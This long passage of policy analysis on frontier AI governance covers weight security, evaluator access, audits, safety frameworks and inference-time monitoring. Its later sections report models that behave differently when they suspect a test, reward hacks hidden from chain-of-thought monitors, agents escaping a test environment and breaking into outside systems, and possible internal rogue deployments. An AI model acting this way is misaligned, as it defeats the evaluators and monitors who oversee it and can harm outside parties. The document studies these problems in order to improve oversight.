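A thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what an open release would provide. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and found real-world precedents for most of them. After interviewing experts in security and AI, RAND proposed five security levels, which have become the usual scale. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop, and RAND suggested measures for reaching it.

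| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and encryption of weights during use |
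| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except where the developer is serving customers |

Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems helps protect weights because they are large. Copying a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. But a popular chatbot has to send out a great deal of text, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on a model's outputs that would stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The check is meant to help developers move from SL3 to SL4.

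RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. The levels are therefore more useful for stating a security goal than for showing that a company with the listed measures has reached it.

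Developers say more about their goals than about their current security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended protection from roughly SL2 to SL4, rising with a model's capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about SL3. But in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies do not publicly state their level and that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. Any company that still stores weights this way doesn't meet RAND's benchmark for SL2, let alone SL3.

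RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of how developers might do so by 2028 or 2029. The draft is meant to address an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and approved with a digital signature. A company would have to start well in advance because suitable buildings and chips take years to develop.

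Even perfect protection of the weights would leave exposed the methods and know-how behind a model, which a person can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to these secrets. A competitor who learned a better training method would still need chips and data to use it, whereas a thief with the weights could run the model almost at once.

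### Deep access without handing over the weights

Giving evaluators more access increases what a dishonest or careless one could leak. A helpful-only model could be used in a real cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and access to its internals might let someone reconstruct part of the weights. Evaluators who work with several developers could also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

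Structured access is one way to reduce the conflict between giving evaluators access and protecting the weights. Evaluators work through an interface that the developer controls, so they can examine a model closely without being able to copy it. An evaluator might submit data for fine-tuning or ask to see activity in one layer of the model. The interface would return the result and record the request, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. RAND recommends a similar arrangement for a developer's own staff at SL3, so a company could build much of the interface for its own security and then let evaluators use it.

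An interface is easiest to protect when it allows only a few simple operations, but white-box evaluators want to try things that nobody has thought of yet. The design by Thiergart and colleagues would worsen this conflict. Research on a model's internals would take place inside a weight enclave, where staff must test and sign all code before it runs. An outside evaluator whose experiment failed might have to wait for approval of every correction, and could easily lose much of a 20-day evaluation to these delays. Developers who adopt such security will probably need to give evaluators more time or agree with them on a set of approved tools before the evaluation starts.

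A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, could let an evaluator test a developer's model even when the two don't trust each other. The developer would load its model, and the evaluator would load its secret test questions. Neither would see the other's material, but both would get the result. This would address the evaluator's worry that a developer running the tests itself has run the wrong ones.

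The technology is not ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved must be online at the same time, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. Two other obstacles are the gap Ansari found for jobs spread over many AI chips and the lack of protection against physical attack. Physical attack is a concern because the developer would usually have the machine in its own building and might want to see the evaluator's questions.

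Developers can already use legal and physical safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, background checks, and rooms where evaluators read documents under supervision. Companies in other industries routinely protect sensitive information from auditors in these ways. These measures take staff time, though, and a broad confidentiality agreement can keep an evaluator's findings from the public as well as from competitors.

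Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. This seems right, since developers have already provided most of its elements and the remaining risks resemble those that other industries manage. AL3 is harder to judge before someone tries it on a closed model. A developer worried about its trade secrets could start by giving evaluators deeper access to the model while sharing less about its training methods, since an interface can limit copying from the model, but evaluators would remember any methods they were told about.

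### The argument over open weights

Publishing the weights lets anyone keep a copy of the model, use it and test it. Evaluators get white-box access without asking permission, signing an agreement or meeting a release deadline, and other researchers can repeat their work on an identical copy years later. But published weights do not come with the training data or the developer's internal test results. An open-weight model can therefore give evaluators AL3 access to the model itself but less information than AL1 requires.

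Open weights give users independence. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' questions to another company, and no foreign government can switch the model off overnight. Customers outside the United States who relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 had no such protection. Curl and Rozenshtein note that open weights may also spread power more widely.

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it, even if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. Users can also remove many of the model's safeguards. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, publishing Fable's weights might well give everyone the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Software defenders would then lose the head start that restricted release was meant to give them.

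If models of similar ability are already public, publishing another model's weights adds little risk, and the benefits to researchers and users will often outweigh it. The case for publishing is much weaker when a model can do serious harm that no public model can. RAND similarly holds that a developer should decide whether to publish by asking whether the risks justify controlling access.

Developers can also release a model in stages, beginning with restricted access, moving to a public interface as defenders adapt, and publishing the weights later if the evidence supports it. Before that last step, evaluators would need at least the fine-tuning access in AL2, because anyone who downloads the model will be able to fine-tune it.

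## Evaluation and audit requirements

Good access lets an evaluator run a useful test, but the force of an evaluation requirement depends mostly on five choices: what developers must test for, who does the testing, at what stage, against what standard, and what happens if the model fails. A law that only required developers to "test frontier models for safety" would leave all five open, so two developers could comply by doing entirely different things.

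### What to test, and who should test it

Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model can do harmful things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators can also measure a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when it has a choice. For example, they might give it a very difficult task and see whether it cheats.

In safeguard tests, testers try to defeat the protections around a model. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) time how long it takes them to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, that time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But the institute still found a way around the safeguards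 of every system it tested, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

Impact evaluations study how a system affects people once it is in use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, software the American justice system uses to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica examined it and found bias against defendants of colour.

How well a requirement works can depend on which test it specifies. A model with alarming capabilities might do well on a safeguard test. That result would be reassuring if people could use the model only through the developer's interface, but not if the developer planned to publish the weights, because users could then remove many of the safeguards. A law that required only safeguard tests would therefore do little to check open-weight models, though it would be a reasonable check on hosted chatbots.

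Developers know their own models best and can test them earliest, but they also have a product to sell. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Government institutes have no product to sell, and AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) nevertheless proposes leaving most of the work to private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. It argues that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would stop any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. AISI's work suggests that a government can build a capable team, although many smaller countries probably couldn't.

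### Stage, standard and consequence

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigation after incidents. Outside evaluators have mostly tested the final version of a model just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, during which a misaligned model could, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit if companies accepted this argument, because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but a test of the finished model cannot catch something that goes wrong during development.

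Whether a model passes an evaluation depends on the standard applied. Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task using a search engine, and 15 per cent can do it with a new model. The model would fail a rule against any measurable increase but pass a rule against doubling the success rate. It might also pass a rule that compared it with other chatbots, if those were already just as helpful. Under this rule, each developer could match its competitors' latest model and still pass, even as the risk rose for everyone.

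An evaluation requirement is a form of disclosure if the developer only has to publish a bad result, but works like a licence if a bad result blocks release. The consequence of a bad result also affects how well developers test, because a developer that will lose months of sales if it finds a dangerous capability has less reason to look hard for one. A legislator who makes the consequence more severe may therefore also need to change who does the testing or specify how much effort they must put in.

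### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as using non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against a standard. An evaluator might find that a model can write working malware. An auditor would also want to know whether the company had found this out itself, whether it then followed its policy, and whether other models at the company had the same ability and weaker safeguards.

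A model evaluation can be entirely accurate and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The evaluator tests the flagship product, while a riskier model is in use internally or at a single customer.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a system prompt after the test, so the result no longer describes what people are using.
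- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as an agent carrying out a long series of steps.
- The public interface is secure, but a thief can get the weights from a poorly protected research server.

METR has assessed Anthropic with different amounts of internal information. Its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) judged the model's ability to do AI research, using access through Anthropic's interface and some information from the company. METR found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks where a program can check the answer. It referred readers to a separate assessment of the company, which used much more internal information, for a broader view of how far Anthropic had automated its research.

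METR's early 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also assessed companies rather than a single model, examining what agents working inside each company could do and how well the company monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without anyone's knowledge. Testing the companies' public products could not have established this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that such studies cover three subjects: what a company's internal incidents reveal about its models, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR lists a second round of assessments for August to October 2026.

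### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how hard it would be to fool the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that keep their weights private. At the lowest level, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
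|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| What auditors examine | One system and the decisions about it | Key systems and wider company practices | Any system, process or decision | Everything, including the tools used for monitoring |
| Access | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; logits; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; compute records; staff interviews | White-box access; all training data; live monitoring; internal messages about safety | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections |
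| What they can find | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| What they could miss | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems | Compromised hardware or monitoring; collusion | Entirely new methods of evasion |
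| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready (estimate of January 2026) | Now | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

These levels measure confidence in a conclusion, whereas Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, measure what an evaluator receives. The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. An AAL-1 auditor sees logits, the raw scores used to compute a model's log-probabilities, but an evaluator gets log-probabilities only at AL2. A law that referred to "level 1" without naming the scale would be ambiguous.

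In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach that level. Most outside evaluators fell short because they had only an ordinary user's access. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

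METR's study of the four companies looks like a step towards AAL-2, because it covered internal models and company practices. But METR assessed only one month, and AAL-2 takes several months. Employee-level access, if companies provide it as promised, would remove one of the main obstacles to AAL-2.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and several of the people who produced them work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, including METR and Apollo. Even so, $1 million is less than 1 per cent of the cost of building a leading model, so money is unlikely to be what keeps the largest developers from AAL-2.

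The dates for the higher levels depend on large investments beginning soon. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic because that level relies partly on hardware that can produce proof of what it ran, and Ansari estimates that the necessary chips are years away from wide use. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4 mainly for very high-stakes purposes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

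### Checking claims about data and models

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors need direct evidence for a company's claims. They can start by rerunning a sample of the company's tests. To check that the public is getting the model they audited, they can build a statistical signature of that model by sending it the same prompts many times and recording how often it gives each answer. If the public version answers in noticeably different proportions, the company has probably changed something. This method needs only ordinary queries, so it works for models of any size, though it could easily miss a change that affects only rare prompts.

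Claims about training data are harder to check, but cryptography can help. A developer can publish a hash of its dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash doesn't disclose the data, but it prevents the developer from later presenting a different dataset as the original. If the developer hashes each document separately and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, it can prove that a particular document was included by revealing one hash for each round of pairing. These proofs are short even for the largest datasets. With a billion documents, a proof takes about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

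Proofs that a document is absent are much weaker. If the hashes are in numerical order, the developer can reveal the two neighbours between which the missing document's hash would fall. This proves that no exact copy is present, but it cannot rule out a paraphrase of a virology paper, for example, because even one extra comma would produce a different hash, which could be anywhere in the list.

A hash also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the dataset it describes. For this, auditors can replay random stretches of training from the developer's checkpoints. If the developer cheated in a fraction *f* of the stretches and auditors repeat *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one is roughly

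1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Suppose the training run has 10,000 stretches and the developer cheated in 1 per cent of them. If auditors repeated 300 stretches chosen at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one where the developer cheated. This would take 3 per cent of the original computation, which for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the entire training of BLOOM. If the developer cheated in only one stretch, the same effort would find it 3 per cent of the time. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a small, targeted change, which might be enough to plant a backdoor.

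A mathematical proof could in principle replace these spot checks. The kind of proof that links an answer to a set of weights could also show that those weights achieved a certain score on a secret test, without revealing the weights or the test. It would not show whether the test was any good. Proving that an entire training run was correct would be far more demanding. If proving an operation took 1,000 times as much computing as performing it, the proof for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which no developer would pay for.

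Secure enclaves avoid this overhead by relying on trusted hardware instead of a mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a mutually protected evaluation on Nvidia H100 chips, using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

None of these methods would reveal a training run that the developer never mentioned. To find one, auditors would need to add up the compute used by all the developer's declared jobs and compare the total with what its chips could have done. The comparison has to be very precise. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and its declared jobs add up to 90 per cent of that. The missing tenth is 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three secret runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Idle chips and failed jobs could easily explain a gap of that size, so auditors would need detailed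 logs to tell whether the missing compute was wasted or used for a hidden run.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which test results will make it add safeguards or stop. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its December 2025 comparison of frameworks covers 12 companies. A typical framework begins with a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. The company then sets a capability threshold, tests whether its models are approaching it, and commits to stronger safeguards if they are. The frameworks most often cover threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

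OpenAI's framework, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

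METR found that all 12 frameworks include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities during testing. Its absence from the other five may be the most serious omission, because a company that doesn't try hard to elicit dangerous capabilities is less likely to find that a model has crossed a threshold.

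METR's figures cover companies' written policies and don't measure compliance, and some frameworks may have changed since December 2025. Frameworks with similar wording can also set different standards. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as competitors' models improve. Meta considers how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could be read as excluding help already available elsewhere. The same test result might therefore trigger safeguards at one company but not at another.

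These frameworks give auditors something to check, since a company that has published a threshold can no longer choose one after seeing the results. But the company still sets the threshold, usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and can amend the policy. An audit against a weak framework would only confirm that the company had followed it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice as well.

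### Models that suspect a test

All of these arrangements assume that a model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In 96 per cent of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

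A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for cases in which it did act, using tools that read the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the report for unclear wording and for barely estimating how the model's behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness affected 43 per cent of transcripts cannot tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it appeared.

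The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. This fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, tests that a model recognises could understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

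Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This might also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned both a test and its subject, the behaviour of agents.

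To correct for test awareness, evaluators would have to measure the gap between test scores and behaviour in real use for each model, rather than assume that every model is a little worse than its score. This requires data from real use, which outside evaluators rarely have. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A legal requirement that covered only the fixed tests would leave out the measurements best suited to checking their results.

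Tests of dangerous capabilities can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a separate incident at AISI, agents with internet access acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed its test design (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing. An evaluation requirement may therefore need a security standard for evaluators as well as the developer, which smaller organisations may find expensive to meet.

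### Who pays the auditor

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A rule that payment must not depend on the result is an obvious first step, but an auditor may still worry that the company won't hire it again after an unfavorable audit.

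Evaluators can depend on a developer even when they work without pay. METR's agreement with Anthropic for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic also controlled access to the model, which was more valuable to METR than a fee.

Other industries limit how much an auditor can earn from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. Under a 10 per cent cap, an auditor would need at least ten clients, and METR found only 12 companies with published safety frameworks. An auditor that worked only on frontier AI would have to serve nearly all of them, leaving little room for competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the cap may need to be higher, or auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

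The shortage of experts causes a similar problem, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for frontier developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in a company they audit, and that other team members disclose any they hold. People moving between companies and audit firms would have to observe a cooling-off period, but recent employees could still contribute as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the lead auditor knows enough to question the subcontractor's work.

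Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient terms, and a body that would inspect auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after Enron, although they concede that conflicts of interest in financial auditing have persisted. At AAL-3, they would also require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. For example, all frontier developers could pay into a common fund, and the oversight body could assign each of them an auditor and pay for it from the fund. A company could then not reward a favourable auditor with more work or drop a critical one, but it might still delay documents or interviews. The oversight body would need the power to penalise such delays, or auditors would at least need to be willing to treat an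 unexplained refusal as evidence against the company.

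## Levers at the time of use

Most evaluations and audits examine a model as its developer built it. Afterwards, people give the model tools, connect it to private data or pay for more computing time per question, any of which can make it more capable without changing its weights. A test before release may underestimate what people will do with the same model a year later. Levers that act while a model is running can respond to these changes.

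### Capability gained after training

*Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "model-level governance" for measures based on what a particular model can do. Such measures depend on the developer finding the model's dangerous abilities before release. "Non-model gains", which are improvements that don't come from a better base model, make those abilities harder to find in time.

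Inference gain comes from using more compute to produce an answer. The model can reason for longer or produce many answers and combine them. With one such technique, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the words or pieces of words a model processes).

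Systems gain comes from the software and tools around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, which is a software flaw that nobody has yet reported or fixed. People outside the model's developer can also build capable systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system for cyber espionage around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once people know how to build such a system, the method can spread freely.

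Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws. Its size is hard to estimate because outsiders can't test it. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would. Few people hold such assets, so asset gain matters mainly for what governments might do with a model.

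Three further changes could add to these gains. Robots could give models physical abilities. Models that keep learning after release could drift away from the behaviour evaluators tested. Widespread use of AI could cause problems that no test of a single model would reveal, such as a chain of errors among trading agents.

Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can do dangerous things as cheap improvements spread, even if the best model still sets the upper limit. They accept that model-level governance remains necessary. The base model does seem to matter, since Big Sleep relied on one at or near the frontier. Their argument still seems right, and it gives developers a reason to retest old models when someone finds a better way to use them.

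### Four layers beyond the model

Developers can adapt their own tests. Instead of looking for a model's maximum ability, they can ask what a particular kind of attacker could get from it with a given budget and amount of time. They can also forecast later improvements, which is easier for inference gain because performance often rises fairly predictably with compute. New tools and software are harder to predict, so Goemans and colleagues propose four further layers of governance:

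- System governance covers companies that build products on top of models. Most language-learning apps and customer-service chatbots don't make a model more dangerous, but the maker of an unusually capable coding agent might need to run its own evaluations.
- Entity governance covers how an organisation makes decisions. For example, a company could require a second review before it lets a model reason for much longer than it did in testing.
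- Agent governance covers what people delegate to AI agents and how agents interact. Its tools include limits on access, identifiers that show which agent took an action, and rules for communication between agents.
- Cloud governance covers the companies that supply computing power. They could verify customers, look for signs of misuse or watch for unusual patterns of inference.

Societal resilience would limit the damage when these layers fail. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, so someone who gets a dangerous design from a model still can't easily obtain the DNA.

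Entity governance covers the organisational processes that the grid of capacities and targets leaves out, but it has little control over open-weight models and can become a formality. System governance must identify a few risky products among a very large number of harmless ones. Nine of the eleven people who wrote the paper work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if responsibility moved to downstream companies. But Google also runs a large cloud business, so it would bear some of the cost of cloud governance.

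### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

*Beyond Training*, published by Samar Ansari in September 2026, gives a more detailed list of 20 mechanisms that act at inference. It classifies them by the same three functions and four readiness ratings as Ansari's hardware taxonomy. The evidence comes mainly from research papers and the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

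A mechanism is "deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product, even if a regulator could not rely on the result. "Near-term" mechanisms need roughly two to three years of further work, and those that "require R&D" need five to ten.

Ansari also considers four settings: regulation within one country, agreements between countries, self-regulation by companies, and rules that cloud platforms and marketplaces set for their customers. The last column shows the settings in which each mechanism would be a primary control point, meaning one central to governance.

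| Function | Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Primary control point in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token accounting | Counts the tokens in each request and answer | Deployable | Domestic regulation; platforms |
| Monitoring | Workload classification | Logs which specialised parts of a model each request activates | Near-term | None |
| Monitoring | Reasoning and cache accounting | Separates reasoning from answers, and new work from reused work | Deployable | None |
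| Monitoring | Regional monitoring | Records which region handled a request | Deployable | International agreements |
| Monitoring | Account identity and tracing | Links requests to a customer's account | Deployable | Domestic regulation; platforms |
| Monitoring | Power and cost monitoring | Measures the energy and cost of each request | Speculative | None |
| Verification | Enclave attestation | Hardware certifies which model ran | Near-term | International agreements |
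| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs | Mathematics proves which model produced an answer without revealing its weights | Requires R&D | None |
| Verification | Output certificates | Hardware-backed certificates link each answer to its input and model | Requires R&D | None |
| Verification | Signed tool calls | A signature shows that nobody has altered an agent's earlier steps | Deployable | International agreements; platforms |
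| Verification | Evaluation reports | A report records which test a model took and its result | Deployable as ordinary reports; requires R&D for cryptographic proof | International agreements |
| Verification | Retrieval records | Logs show which documents a model consulted and cited | Deployable | None |
| Verification | Monitoring of written reasoning | A person or program reads the model's chain of thought | Deployable | Self-regulation |
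| Enforcement | Licensing and access control | Only authorised customers can use the model | Deployable | Domestic regulation; platforms |
| Enforcement | Output filters | Software blocks harmful requests or answers | Deployable | Domestic regulation; platforms |
| Enforcement | Geographic limits | The provider restricts where it runs or offers the model | Deployable | Domestic regulation; international agreements; platforms |
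| Enforcement | Rate limits | The provider caps how much each customer can use | Deployable | Domestic regulation; platforms |
| Enforcement | Action permissions | Rules specify what an agent may do | Deployable | Platforms |
| Enforcement | Sandboxing | An agent's tools run in an isolated environment | Deployable | Platforms |
| Enforcement | Off-switch | The provider suspends a customer or withdraws a model | Deployable | Domestic regulation; platforms |

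Fifteen of the 20 levers are deployable, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative. They are much readier for use than the hardware levers, mainly because providers built most of these tools to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out capacity.

Some ratings are debatable. Ansari rates enclave attestation near-term and power monitoring speculative, yet attributes the absence of both largely to providers' product decisions. The snapshot will also become outdated quickly. As evidence for evaluation reports, Ansari lists an OpenAI service that the company had scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

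### Monitoring requests

For each customer request, the provider's server counts the tokens in the request, in the answer and, for reasoning models, in the reasoning that leads to the answer. The provider returns these counts with the answer and uses them to calculate the bill. Suppose two customers each receive a 200-token answer, but one answer took 100 tokens of reasoning and the other took 100,000. The provider can tell from the counts, without reading either conversation, that the second customer used far more inference compute.

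The count doesn't show whether the model was proving a theorem or looking for a way to hack a bank. A fixed warning level, like a fixed limit on training compute, would also become outdated as models get more efficient.

In account tracing, the provider links each request to a customer's account and keeps a log, so investigators can find out who sent a suspicious request. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, although it lets some approved customers exclude their content. Account tracing is weaker than a full know-your-customer check because an account may show who pays but not who is typing, and one person can spread requests over several accounts.

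Regional monitoring has a similar limitation. A provider's records show the region it routed a request to, not the physical location of the chips that handled it. A regulator who doubted the records would need a hardware location check.

### Verifying what a model did

An agent's work often passes back and forth between the provider and the customer's computer. The model writes its reasoning and asks to use a tool, such as one that searches the customer's files. The provider attaches a cryptographic signature. The customer's software runs the search and returns the result with the signed material. The provider then checks the signature before the model continues, and the check fails if anyone has changed the signed material.

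Anthropic and Google both use such signatures, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects requests that lack a required one. The signature protects the continuity of the agent's work, but it doesn't show that the work was safe, and it doesn't currently let an outside auditor independently confirm what happened.

A customer could use enclave attestation to check whether the provider ran the model that auditors tested. Google rents out suitable machines, but none of the four providers offers this check through its ordinary model interface. *Beyond Training* treats the omission as a commercial choice, though the obstacle may still be partly technical for models that run on many chips at once.

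A second model can monitor the first model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and flag problems such as a plan to cheat. Providers differ in how much of this reasoning they let customers see. Anthropic can return the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, and some of its most capable models return nothing by default. OpenAI gives only summaries. Google shows the reasoning in its own console but sends customers' software an encrypted signature.

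Even full access is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), pressure on the model's written reasoning reduced hacking-related terms by 61 per cent. But the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Cheng (2026) quotes this result in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody noticed this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

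A regulator could require companies to disclose a model's reasoning and still learn little from it. The regulator would also need to know whether training had rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good.

### Limiting what a model can do

An output filter is usually a separate program that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both. It estimates how likely the text is to contain a particular kind of harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. All four providers offer filters. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers can configure, and Anthropic runs filters on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers call separately, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds for four categories of harm.

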